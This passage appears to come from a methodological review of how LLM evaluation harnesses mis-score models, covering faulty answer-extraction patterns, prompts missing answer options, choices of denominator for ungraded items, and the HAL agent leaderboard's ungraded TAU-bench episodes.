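Whether running out of tokens is the model's failure depends on why the limit exists. If the budget is part of the task, for instance because the product must answer within two seconds, a model that overruns has failed, and the evaluator should report it as a failure. If the limit is left over from a time when models replied with a single letter, the harness has interrupted the model. A practical test is to rerun the affected items with a much larger limit. When the auditors did something similar, Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4 went from near zero to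 above 80%. The looping agents in OmniStepBench would probably have kept looping with a larger limit, in which case the limit did not cause their failure.

In the third case, the text itself passes every check. BBQ, the test of social bias described earlier, counts "unknown" as the unbiased answer to many of its questions. Its data files store the answer options in a separate field from the question. Gringras's main harness copied the options into the prompt, but a second program, written later to test three commercial agent frameworks, did not. The models therefore received the questions without options and replied in their own words, in full and without any error. Across four models and three frameworks, they chose "unknown" 0% of the time because the prompt never listed it as an option.

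At first, putting a model inside an agent framework seemed to make it drastically more biased, and Gringras notes that there was a plausible explanation for this. Gringras found the bug only after reading the exact text the models had received and comparing how many answers in each experimental condition were usable. The models had written complete replies, but to a different item from the one in the benchmark. These replies fail the third condition, and detecting such errors requires a record of the prompt as sent as well as the reply.

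Another experiment in the same study suggests that the missing options did not make the models biased. Gringras gave five models matched BBQ questions with and without options, and they scored 94.3% with options and 99.2% without. A model judge graded the open answers, so a sensible reply in a model's own words could earn credit. The two scores come from different grading methods and aren't strictly comparable, but they make a drop to 0% very hard to believe.

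A model's replies don't always show that part of the question was missing. Degtiarev and colleagues removed the images from MMStar to see which questions models could answer from the text alone. The share of answers from which their tools could not read an option rose from 10.3% to 67.5% for gpt-5-nano and from zero to 20.5% for InternVL3-8B, but only from zero to 1.1% for Ristretto-3B. Ristretto-3B kept choosing options, so its replies would have given an evaluator almost no hint that the images were missing.

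Sometimes the system under test removes the options itself. Gringras also studied a "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into smaller ones, has the model answer each separately, and combines the results. The calls that answered the smaller questions almost never received the options. In a sample of these calls, traces of the options appeared in at most 4% of the inputs at any position. The final call did receive the full question, and the scaffold itself was being tested, so its answers count as genuine responses. Across the four benchmarks, this scaffold lowered the measured safety rate by 7.3 points. The drop matters to a developer who intends to deploy the scaffold, but it doesn't show whether the model's values change inside an agent, since part of it may come from the lost options.

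## Errors in reading the answer out of the response

A complete and genuine reply can still get the wrong grade if the harness misreads it. The extractor may find no answer, in which case the harness can record a blank that someone can count later. It may also extract an answer the model did not give, and nobody can tell that the recorded letter is wrong without checking the reply. Evaluators often report a parse rate, the share of replies from which the extractor got an answer, but this rate counts misread answers as successes.

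### How extractors work

The simplest extractor looks for one fixed pattern, as CyberMetric's does, and finds nothing in a reply such as "It's C".

To recover replies like that, many harnesses try several patterns in turn, as in the HTTPS example earlier. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists five for multiple-choice tests. They look for a letter after the word "answer", a letter after a check mark and "answer", a letter after "the answer is", a letter and closing parenthesis alone on a line, and a letter and period at the start of a line. If all five fail, the program collects every letter that follows "answer" or "correct" and takes the last one.

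The order of the patterns matters because the first match decides the result. As printed, the chain ignores case, and its first pattern takes whatever letter follows "answer" and a space. In "The answer is C", it would take the "i" of "is", and the program would stop before reaching the pattern written for that phrase. This error probably did little harm in that study, because a language model also extracted an answer from each reply, and its answer took precedence over the patterns' result.

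If a pattern matches in several places, the extractor needs a rule for choosing among the matches, usually the first or the last.

Comparing answer probabilities, the other scoring style described earlier, avoids reading text. It always yields an answer, though not necessarily the one the model would have written. On RedSage-Bench, Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the harness compared probabilities and 45.7% when it read generated text. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% with probabilities and 85.9% with generated text. The researchers could not run the comparison for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the hosted services do not expose the necessary probabilities.

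Finally, a language model can extract the answer. The standardized harness in the same audit uses GPT-5.4, with instructions to find the explicit final answer, ignore letters that appear only while the reply discusses other options, and never correct or infer an answer. In one case, Llama-3.3 had to name the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. It named the correct type early on, then contradicted itself several times and never settled on an answer. The extractor returned "NONE", whereas a program that searched the whole reply for the reference answer would have given credit. A model extractor can also misread replies. In a sample of 120 deliberately difficult cases, human annotators judged 113 of the extractor's decisions correct.

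### "I can determine that..."

Gringras documents a misreading in unusual detail. The study asks whether safety scores measured on a bare model still hold when the model works inside a scaffold. Six models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, faced the same 2,617 test items in four setups:

- a direct call to the model;
- ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools;
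- a pair of agents, in which a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's draft;
- the map-reduce scaffold described earlier, which splits up the question.

The items tested social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinions) and refusals (XSTest and OR-Bench). Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting data. A fixed extraction rule handled about four fifths of the 60,112 scored replies, and a model judge graded the rest. ReAct and the critic each lowered the pooled safety rate by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that the registered plan treated as practically equivalent. With effects this small, a modest extraction error could change the conclusion.

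The bug appeared in a smaller, exploratory comparison of agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents. One test in it used factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention, with two options, A and B. Gringras wrote the scorer for this comparison later than the main one and under more time pressure. When it needed a fallback, it searched the reply for this pattern:

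`\b([A-Z])\b`

The brackets match any capital letter, and each `\b` marks the edge of a word, so the pattern matches any capital letter that stands alone.

1. The model replies "I can determine that..." and goes on to give its answer.
2. The search runs from the start of the reply and stops at the first match, the pronoun "I".
3. The scorer records that the model chose option I.
4. The reference answer is A or B, so the scorer marks the reply wrong whatever the model answered.

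A reply of just the letter "A" is read correctly. Replies under the CrewAI framework averaged one character, while those under OpenAI's Agents SDK averaged 765, so CrewAI appeared to be 48 points better on the same kind of factual question. After Gringras restricted the pattern to the letters A to E, the gap fell to 15 points, which Gringras attributes to remaining differences in how the replies were formatted. Gringras estimates that this one pattern caused an error of 32 to 41 points.

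The repaired pattern can still extract the wrong answer, because "A" is also an English word. It would extract A from a reply that began "A transformer uses self-attention, so the answer is B". Such replies could account for some of the remaining 15 points.

Gringras used a specification curve, which repeats an analysis under many combinations of defensible choices to check whether the finding holds. The main curve had 18 combinations: three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models, and two treatments of unreadable answers (counting them as unsafe or dropping them). A broader curve varied nine choices across 384 combinations. The harmful effect of map-reduce appeared in all 18 combinations of the main curve, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on those choices.

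The curve did not reveal the lone-letter bug because Gringras kept the extraction rule fixed, following the registered plan. The main curve also used only data from the main study. Running it on the framework data would not have helped much, because the two treatments of unreadable answers affect only blanks, and the scorer had recorded "I" as a successful reading. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw replies beside their scores.

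The extractor in the main study checked each letter against the options the benchmark allows. With the same check, the framework scorer would have rejected "I" and recorded a blank. This would not have recovered the model's answer, but repeated blanks from one framework for responses hundreds of characters long would have been much easier to notice than a low score.

### The same replies under different rules

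The choice between the first and the last match can matter as much as the pattern. Llama 4 tends to reason at length and mention several options before it answers. When Gringras took the last valid answer marker in each reply instead of the first, Llama 4's score on BBQ with direct prompting rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. The other models answered more briefly, and their scores changed little.

Berriche and colleagues show how an extractor that takes the first matching letter can misread replies on SECURE, a benchmark on the security of industrial systems. One question asks which incident involved a rogue device taking control of emergency systems, and the correct option is B, the 2017 Dallas siren incident. The model Primus-Merged began its reply by copying out the list of options, so the extractor took the A at the top of the list. On one of the benchmark's tasks, 950 of the model's 1,072 replies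 contained a copied list or an explanation instead of a plain choice.

Taking the last match can also produce errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a widely available script for MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in several languages. The script takes the last number after a fixed phrase such as "Answer:" and treats a period as a decimal point. But German uses the period to separate thousands, so the script would find the right text in a German reply of "2.000", meaning two thousand, and convert it to 2. German and French scores can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

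Re-scoring stored replies isolates such effects. RedSage-Bench's code computes three scores from the same output and does not name one as official. Exact match requires the reply to contain only the correct answer, prefix match requires it to begin with the correct answer, and the third rule searches the text with a pattern. Berriche and colleagues report all three scores.

| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
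|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Primus-Merged often gives the correct letter and then continues in prose, which explains its jump from 0.3% to 80.0%. The choice of rule mattered far less for most models, and the median gap among the affected models was 1.3 points. A developer who tested the harness only on GPT-5.4 would have seen almost no difference among the three rules.

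The GPT-OSS row is suspect for a different reason. The model scored 25.5% under the pattern search, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, but between 80% and 90% on the same tasks under the standardized procedure. The search was probably picking up stray letters. This error is harder to notice than the exact-match score of 0.1% because a weak model could plausibly score 25.5%.

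The audit found a similar conflict in tasks on the severity of software vulnerabilities. The model has to write a CVSS vector, a coded string describing how an attack works and how much damage it does. CTI-Bench's instructions call for the vector on the last line, but its released extractor accepts the last vector anywhere in the reply. AthenaBench's extractor checks only the last line. The auditors applied both rules to the ten models' stored CTI-Bench replies. The rules gave different results for 30.4% of the 7,142 replies in which at least one of them found a vector, or 21.7% of all 10,000 replies. The rate was zero for GPT-5.4 and 96.5% for Primus-Merged, which in one case gave the correct vector and then described an unrelated course unit.

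Both rules are reasonable interpretations of the task. The rule that accepts a vector anywhere in the reply recovers a right answer followed by rambling, but it would also accept a vector that the model mentioned and then rejected. The disagreement rate measures how much the results depend on the rule, but someone has to read the replies to find out which rule extracts a given model's answers more accurately.

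### Whether an unreadable answer is a wrong answer

Some models produce far more unreadable answers than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often pattern matching failed for dozens of combinations of model and benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, it failed on 97.6% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model (1.7 billion parameters) and on almost none from the 9-billion version. Sometimes the larger model had the higher failure rate. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the rate was 4.9% for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model and 21.2% for the 70-billion one. How a harness handles unreadable answers can therefore affect which of two models scores higher.

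The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, which describes how scorers work in its evaluation framework, Inspect, treats a badly formatted answer as the model's failure. If the required pattern is absent, Inspect's extraction scorers mark the answer incorrect, keep it in the total and record the reason as "invalid_response_format". If Inspect can't read a model judge's verdict, it instead leaves the item unscored, because the judge is part of the measuring instrument. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), a study of evaluations in Korean and English, also counts unreadable answers as wrong, because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test.

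The argument for this policy is that the prompt asked for a format, so a model that did not use it did not complete the whole task. The policy also takes little compute, is predictable, and avoids using a second model that might improve a vague answer while reading it.

Berriche and colleagues take the opposite view for their eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They read every reply for its meaning because none of the benchmarks is meant to test formatting, and they add that one that was would need a different policy. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, similarly argues that minor formatting differences such as bold type should matter only in tests like IFEval, which measures whether models follow instructions. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, pattern matching ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B, but human graders and a model judge both ranked it lower.

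*The Format Tax* (2026) compares ordinary generation with a method that restricts the model's output to the required format. The restriction raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy, counting a correct answer in any format, fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If validity and correctness were independent, strict scoring, which counts invalid replies as wrong, would have shown accuracy rising from about 32% to 51%, even though the models' answers had, if anything, become slightly worse.

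The strict policy also requires the prompt to state the format clearly, which CyberMetric's placeholder did not do, and the extractor to accept every reply that follows that format. UK AISI tells authors to match their extraction rules to the format they request, but a harness can't enforce this. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* tested the second requirement. Extraction failed on 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B-It's replies in Korean and 13.33% of its replies in English. The gap alone didn't justify blaming the model, because it might reflect either the model's weaker Korean or Korean patterns that missed ordinary phrasing. The researchers improved the Korean patterns, re-scored all the replies and concluded that extraction was unlikely to be the main reason why models ranked differently in the two languages.

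Whether to count a correct answer in the wrong format as an error depends on the claim the score is meant to support. If a company feeds a model's output into other software, such an answer is a failure, so strict scoring is the right way to measure how often the whole system works. The result holds only for the format tested. Claims about instruction-following also need strict scoring, because scoring for meaning alone would not measure whether the model followed the format instructions.

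To support a claim about what a model knows, a grader needs to judge the meaning of the response, especially when a low score is supposed to be reassuring. If a model correctly explains how to exploit a vulnerability but omits the word "Answer:", the explanation is just as useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

Evaluators can often avoid the choice by reporting two numbers. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) repairs malformed output before grading it, and separately reports how often each model followed the format unaided. In the setup that handled one scientific paper at a time, 65% of outputs from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model were malformed, typically because the model had labeled its list "result" or "data" instead of "answers". The study found that how well a model followed the format did not track the quality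 of its content. With both numbers, software developers can anticipate formatting problems, and other readers are less likely to conclude that the model can't extract evidence.

### What the parse rate shows

A low parse rate is a clear warning that a score may be wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own tests of whether small changes to a benchmark's questions alter the scores of two open models. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, their pattern for extracting answers could read only 44% of the replies, and the program marked the other 56% wrong by default. If the pattern read those 44% correctly, the true score could be anywhere from the reported score to 56 points higher.

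The missing answers also distorted the comparison the researchers cared about. Changing a question's layout changed the style of the reply, which affected whether the pattern matched. The model's apparent sensitivity to layout came largely from the extractor. Li and colleagues propose that an audit should rely on pattern matching only if it extracts an answer from at least 95% of replies. That is a sensible minimum, but the remaining replies could still change a score by up to five percentage points, more than the gap between many neighboring models on a leaderboard.

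A parse rate of 100% is weak evidence that replies were read correctly, since a program that returned "A" for every reply would also achieve it. More realistically, suppose a strict pattern reads 80 of 100 replies, all correctly, and a loose fallback reads the other 20, 14 of them correctly. The parse rate rises from 80% to 100%, and the share of replies read correctly rises from 80% to 94%. The fallback is worth having, but it turns six visible blanks into hidden errors. If it had read only five of the 20 correctly, the parse rate would still be 100%. The harness that found answer letters in SecEval's error messages had the same weakness, since finding a letter does not show that the model gave it as an answer.

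Li and colleagues switched to comparing answer probabilities because this brings the parse rate to 100% by construction. While fixing another bug, they introduced a new one in their scorer for ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognize toxic statements. The scorer requested the 50 most likely next tokens and searched them for the tokens that stood for "toxic" and "not toxic". On most items neither was in the list, so the scorer treated both as impossible and defaulted to the more common label in the dataset. Every item received an answer, and the score stayed exactly the same when the researchers changed the layout or wording of the questions, which could easily have been mistaken for robustness. They found the bug only by inspecting the probabilities for individual items.

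Structured output has the same limitation. In one part of *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), models had to select pieces of evidence by identifier and return them in JSON, a standard data format. A program could read the JSON in 35 of the 40 runs, but in two of those 35 the model had selected an identifier that did not exist. Checking against the list of real identifiers catches this error, as checking against a list of valid letters catches "I", but it can't catch a real identifier that the extractor took from the wrong part of the reply.

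Someone has to compare an extractor's output with the replies by hand to estimate how often it picks the wrong answer, because the parse rate measures only how often it finds any answer. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports such a check on 500 replies from different tasks and model families. The extractor found an answer in 98.7% of cases, and the rate of false positives, where it returned something the model had not given as its answer, was 0.9%. That is four or five replies, too few to show whether the misreadings were concentrated in one model.

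## Ungraded items and the choice of denominator

Even when a harness reads every reply correctly, the choice of which items to include in the denominator can change the score. An item is attempted if the harness tried to run it, answered if the record holds a genuine response, graded if the grader returned a verdict, and counted if it is included in the denominator. The graded fraction is the number of graded items divided by the number attempted.

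A harness may store a zero for an item its grader never received, so an item can count toward the score without being graded. Suppose a harness attempts 100 items. Ten requests fail at the server, ten replies hit the output limit before reaching an answer, and the grader marks 60 of the other 80 correct. The graded fraction is 80%, and the score depends on how the harness treats the 20 ungraded items.

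| Treatment of the 20 ungraded items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All count as wrong | 60/100 | 60% |
| Cut-off replies count as wrong, server failures drop out | 60/90 | 66.7% |
| All drop out | 60/80 | 75% |

The harness can also report the ungraded items separately. This doesn't change the score, but a reader who has the counts can calculate the other rows.

### What each policy assumes

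Let n be the number of items attempted, g the number graded and c the number graded correct. Let q be the share of ungraded items that would have passed if the grader had received a proper answer for them. The accuracy over all attempted items is then

accuracy = (c + q × (n − g)) / n

Counting ungraded items as wrong sets q to 0 and gives a score of c/n. Leaving them out sets q to c/g and gives a score of c/g, which assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. That assumption is plausible if a brief server outage left the items ungraded, but less so if long, difficult questions are the ones that run into the output limit.

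Some benchmarks count failures as wrong for reasons other than estimating q. *JMed48k* (2026), which draws on Japanese medical licensing exams, marks every refusal, unreadable reply, failed call and lost result as incorrect. This keeps the denominator the same for all models and stops a model from raising its score by declining hard questions. These reasons are good when the model caused the failure, but weaker when the harness lost the result. The policy also penalizes some sensible replies. When the researchers removed the images from questions, GPT-5 models sometimes explained that the figure was missing and gave no answer, and the scorer marked those replies wrong.

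*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of current Australian clinical policy, does the opposite. It leaves out failed calls and unreadable replies, lists each kind separately, and calculates how the scores would change if unreadable replies counted as wrong.

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) gives each of its 294 items a status and decides by the cause of a failure whether the item stays in the denominator. Unreadable replies and replies that hit the output cap score zero and stay in. The study drops items lost to a server or sandbox error and, when this happens, reports results with both denominators. It counts cap hits separately from unreadable replies because the researchers chose the cap. They fixed these rules before the runs, so they could not pick the denominator that gave the better result.

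The policy matters most when one of the systems being compared fails more often than the other. *Rollout Cards* (Masters et al., 2026) compared two published submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Both used the same version of GPT-4o, but the SWE-agent scaffold produced no patch for 50 tasks and the Agentless scaffold for only four. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 if only submitted patches count. The 15.6-point lead seems right for someone choosing a repair tool, who needs a patch for every task.

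### Two readable answers in 1,000

Leaving unreadable answers out of the denominator can greatly inflate a score, as CTI-Bench shows. One of its tasks gives the model a description of a software vulnerability and asks for the code of the underlying weakness type. The released scorer divides the number of correct answers by the number of readable ones. Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to the 1,000 questions. Another 945 replies contained text but no weakness code, and some were only a repeated number. Both readable answers were correct, so Gemma-4 scored 100.0%, whereas dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%.

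On this task, three models' scores differed by more than five points between the two calculations, and changing the denominator reverses the models' order.

| Model | Correct out of readable | Correct out of attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Primus-Nemotron | 71.7% | 9.1% |
| Foundation-Sec | 69.1% | 63.6% |

Neither of Gemma-4's scores is a good measure of its knowledge. It scored 70.9% under the auditors' standardized procedure, which generated new replies. The 0.2% would at least have prompted someone to look at the replies, but a perfect score might have been announced without that check.

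AthenaBench has the same problem on its severity-rating task because its scorer drops unreadable ratings. The task's score depends on how far each rating is from the reference. When the auditors kept the unreadable ratings and assigned each the largest possible error, nine of the ten models lost points, with a median loss of 55.9 and a maximum of 85.4. That assumption is harsh, so these figures are best read as upper bounds on how much dropping the ratings inflated the scores.

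### The agent that the grader often never saw

HAL, the agent leaderboard described earlier, is a more instructive case because its maintainers set out to make agent evaluation more reliable. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) describe a shared harness they used for 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. They also published the traces, which made an outside audit possible.

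On TAU-bench Airline, the flight-reservation test described earlier, HAL ran nine models under both Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark, and the Generalist, HAL's own general-purpose agent. Liu compared the two scaffolds on the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database. Across the nine models, the Generalist trailed by 13 points, and it scored lower with eight of them. A reader could reasonably have concluded that a general-purpose agent is much less accurate on a specialized job.

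Before Liu's report, HAL's results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, listed each entry's accuracy, cost and number of runs, but not the fraction of items that had been graded. OpenAI's o4-mini model, at its high reasoning setting, appeared twice, with accuracies of 56% and 18%.

TAU-bench judges an episode by its result, so it waits for the episode to end before it compares databases. It recognizes two endings. Either the agent calls a terminating tool, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or the simulated customer replies with a special stop marker. The Generalist often finishes without triggering either of them:

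1. The Generalist runs its own loop of reasoning and tool calls until it has finished.
2. It sends the customer one closing message and exits.
3. If it transferred the customer to a human along the way, the episode has formally ended and the grader has run.
4. If it did not, the simulated customer receives a message it wasn't expecting and usually replies without the stop marker.
5. No further step follows, so the grader never compares the databases, and HAL stores a reward of zero.

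The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes and 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded episodes had a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so the agent had not run out of steps.

### Grading the missing half

Liu recomputed the scores without running an agent or calling a model. HAL encrypts its traces but publishes a script to decrypt them. Liu installed the TAU-bench version specified in HAL's setup and replaced the simulated customer with a stub. Liu treated an episode as graded if its record contained a positive reward or a copy of the reference actions, which the grader leaves there when it runs. For every other episode, Liu replayed the agent's actions on the database and applied the benchmark's reward function.

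Across all its runs on the 41 tasks, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Tool-Calling's accuracy barely changed, because nearly all of its episodes already had a verdict. On the nine models they share, the 13-point gap between the two disappeared. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
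| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The tie is between scores pooled across the nine models. The Generalist still trails for seven of them, mostly by a few points, but its leads on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet offset those deficits. Each model has only 40 to 82 Generalist episodes, too few to tell whether gaps that small are real. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the change, which favored the Generalist for every model.

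The replay may have rewarded the Generalist for doing nothing, since most of the gain comes from the read-only tasks described earlier, which an idle agent can pass. Liu responds that Tool-Calling's graded episodes had already benefited from the same rule. On write tasks, which an idle agent fails, Liu found that the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33. In each of the 23 ungraded episodes that now passed, the agent's tool calls included the required change, so HAL had recorded 23 solved tasks as failures. The gain on write tasks is much smaller than the overall gain, so the tie depends heavily on accepting TAU-bench's rule for read-only tasks.

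The replay seems sound. Liu reran the grader at each recorded ending and reproduced the stored reward for all 1,951 graded records. A harder check, which replayed only the agent's own actions, matched the stored reward in 97% of Tool-Calling's graded episodes and 84% of the Generalist's. In almost all of the Generalist's mismatches, the original grader had passed the episode and the replay failed it, so 0.43 is more likely too low than too high.

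A newer HAL page on the original airline test, *Benchmark*, reports that 24 of the 50 tasks have known issues in grading or specification, such as wrong answer keys. The 0.43 is therefore a poor measure of how well the agent serves customers. The comparison between the two scaffolds is less affected, because both were run on the same flawed tasks.

HAL's maintainers reproduced the finding and now label the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's.

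### Worst-case bounds

HAL's label is right as a matter of arithmetic. The unknown q in the formula above can't be less than 0 or more than 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible accuracy and setting it to 1 gives the highest:

c/n ≤ accuracy ≤ (c + n − g)/n

The two limits differ by (n − g)/n, which is one minus the graded fraction. Ungraded items therefore make a score uncertain by two percentage points when 98% of items are graded, and by 49 points when 51% are graded.

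An invented run has n = 1,000 items attempted, g = 510 graded and c = 300 correct. The lower limit on accuracy is 300/1,000, or 30%, and the upper limit is (300 + 490)/1,000, or 79%. Accuracy among graded items alone is 300/510, or 58.8%. This figure always falls between the limits, but the counts alone don't establish it as the best estimate.

These numbers are close to the Generalist's, whose overall accuracy is known to be 0.43. If about 51% of its episodes on the 41 tasks were also graded, then roughly 27% of the ungraded episodes passed, less than half the rate among the graded ones. Leaving out the ungraded episodes would have given the Generalist an accuracy of about 59%, which is 16 points too high. HAL scored them as zero, which made the accuracy 13 points too low. Both common policies therefore give the wrong accuracy, and only grading the episodes could give the right one.

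For Gemma-4 on the CTI-Bench task, the two denominators gave scores of 0.2% and 100%. These are also the lower and upper limits on its possible score, so the run gave almost no information about the model.

When few answers are missing, the lower and upper limits on accuracy can be close enough to be useful. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which tests how models reason about preferences, reports one model's accuracy on 4,320 tasks as 83.54% if missing answers are counted as wrong, 85.36% if they are excluded, and 85.67% if they are all counted as correct. For a stricter metric that scores tasks in pairs, the limits are further apart, at 70.37% and 73.61%. One missing answer can leave the result for a whole pair unknown, so the share of missing answers understates the uncertainty in such metrics.

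Comparisons need more care, because the missing answers could favor either side. *AMEL* (2026) measures how earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's later judgments. A program could not read 7.09% of the 84,088 responses, but the rate was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B, 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and only 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The study reassigned every unreadable response to shrink the measured effect as much as possible, then to enlarge it as much as possible. The effect kept its direction in both cases, so its direction doesn't depend on what the unreadable responses contained, though its size remained uncertain. Neither extreme is likely, since all the unreadable responses would have to change the effect in the same direction.

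These limits cover only missing verdicts. They assume that the recorded verdicts are right, and they don't include the uncertainty from testing a limited number of items.

### As assigned or as completed

Clinical trials have a similar problem when participants stop taking a drug. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps all participants in the group they were assigned to, while a per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the treatment plan. If side effects drive the sickest participants to quit, those who remain will look healthier than the control group even if the drug does nothing for their illness.

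Gringras compares scaffolds using both an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts unreadable multiple-choice answers as unsafe, and a per-protocol analysis, which leaves them out. For Gemini 3 Pro, the choice of analysis determines whether the ReAct scaffold appears to make the model less safe or safer.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Unreadable answers | Safe, counting them as unsafe | Safe, leaving them out |
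|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 1.0% | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| ReAct | 3.4% | 91.8% | 95.0% |
| Effect of ReAct | | −1.6 points | +0.6 points |

A 2.4-point difference in unreadable answers was enough to reverse the sign of a small effect. Large effects are less likely to change sign. For example, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 14.7 points under one analysis and 10.7 under the other.

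Which analysis to use depends on the claim being made. The first suits someone deploying Gemini inside ReAct, while the second is closer to the model's own tendencies. The hosting service may have caused some of the unreadable answers. Gemini's answers were unreadable 3.0% of the time through one service, which limited output to 1,024 tokens, and 0.6% of the time through each of two others.

The comparison with medicine is limited because a participant who quits over side effects provides evidence about the drug, while a blood sample that the laboratory forgot to test does not. Nobody would record the untested sample as a death. The Generalist's ungraded episodes resemble these forgotten samples. Gringras's intention-to-treat analysis likewise excludes some records for reasons unrelated to the model's safety, including about 2,000 from the wrong version of Gemini. It also excludes the empty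 responses mentioned earlier, which a strict intention-to-treat analysis would have kept.

### How Inspect divides the cases

UK AISI's Inspect framework gives a scorer three main outcomes for an item. It can return a verdict, which counts in the score. It can raise an error if the scoring breaks down, for example because a container died. Or it can mark the item unscored if scoring ran but produced no verdict, typically because a model judge's output had no identifiable grade.

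UK AISI illustrates this with four items: one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict from the judge. If the run continues past the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, since only the first two items count. The graded fraction is also 1/2, so the worst-case limits on accuracy over all four items are 25% and 75%. An optional setting also scores the agent's partial work on items where its run failed. With that setting on, if the third item had failed during the agent's run instead of during scoring, and the partial work was wrong, the accuracy would be 1/3.

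The distinction described earlier depends on whether the model's output or the judge's was unreadable. It works only if the harness attributes the failure correctly, and in the HAL case the harness attributed a failure between the scaffold and the grader to the agent.

According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect by default stops at the first item that raises an error. This makes completion more informative than it is for most harnesses, though an unscored item raises no error and won't stop the run. A user can instead allow errors up to a maximum share of items, such as 10%, or a maximum number, such as five, or set Inspect never to stop for errors. With a 10% tolerance, errors alone can widen the gap between the worst-case limits by up to ten percentage points. If a user turns off the limit and scores the items that raised errors, Inspect marks the log "success" however many items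 failed.

Rerunning failed items can bias the score. If a bug in an agent occurs mainly on one kind of task, the agent gets extra attempts at those tasks and may do better on them than it otherwise would. UK AISI therefore advises users to check afterward whether the retried items scored differently from the rest.

Averaging repeated runs can also hide missing answers and missing scores. Inspect can run each item several times, in what it calls epochs, and average the results. A scorer can label an empty reply "no answer" instead of "incorrect", but the default averaging turns both labels into zero before it computes the score. It also skips unscored epochs, so an item that was correct once and unscored once averages to 1.0, and the summary lists it as scored.

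For example, suppose a run has 100 items with two epochs each, and the judge fails on one epoch of every item. UK AISI's rules would produce a summary of 100 scored items and no unscored ones, although half of the 200 attempts received no verdict. The records of the individual epochs keep the original results, so the graded fraction should come from those records and not from the summary.

### What 50 repositories show beside the score

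Masters and colleagues read the code of 50 popular repositories for evaluating and training agents, including harnesses, benchmarks and libraries. They looked at what each does when a model call or a judge fails, an output is unreadable or an episode stops partway. None of them shows, next to the main score, how many runs failed, errored or were skipped.

| What happens to failures | Entries |
|---|---|
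| They drop out with no visible count | 31 |
| They count silently toward the score | 11 |
| A log records them, but not beside the score | 9 |

The entries add up to 51 because one repository handles failures in two ways. The audit covers what the software displays, not how often runs fail or how far the typical score is off. Some of the 50 repositories would look fine to a user who reads the logs. But 42 of the 51 entries either drop failures without a visible count or include them in the score, and a reader of the published score can't tell which policy applied or how much it changed the score.

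Masters and colleagues propose publishing the full record of each run with a list of everything excluded from the score. Other researchers could then apply a different denominator without rerunning the agents, but publishing the record takes work, and privacy or licensing restrictions can prevent it. Liu suggests the smaller step of printing the graded fraction next to every score. The Generalist's entry would have been "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%".

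## How often the grader itself is wrong

An answer's score depends on the grader's verdict, which can be wrong. Auditors can measure how often by comparing verdicts with a standard. For most graders, the standard is the benchmark's own rule, applied by careful people. A test suite is itself the rule, so auditors have to check whether it passes work that meets the task's requirements and fails work that doesn't.

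### From the reported rate to the true rate

A grader that sorts answers into two classes can make two kinds of mistake, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them. In a test of how often attackers can get a model to do something harmful, sensitivity (Se) is the share of successful attacks that the grader marks as successful, and specificity (Sp) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as failed. If 2% of attacks succeed, a grader that marks every attack as failed has an accuracy of 98%, a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 0%.

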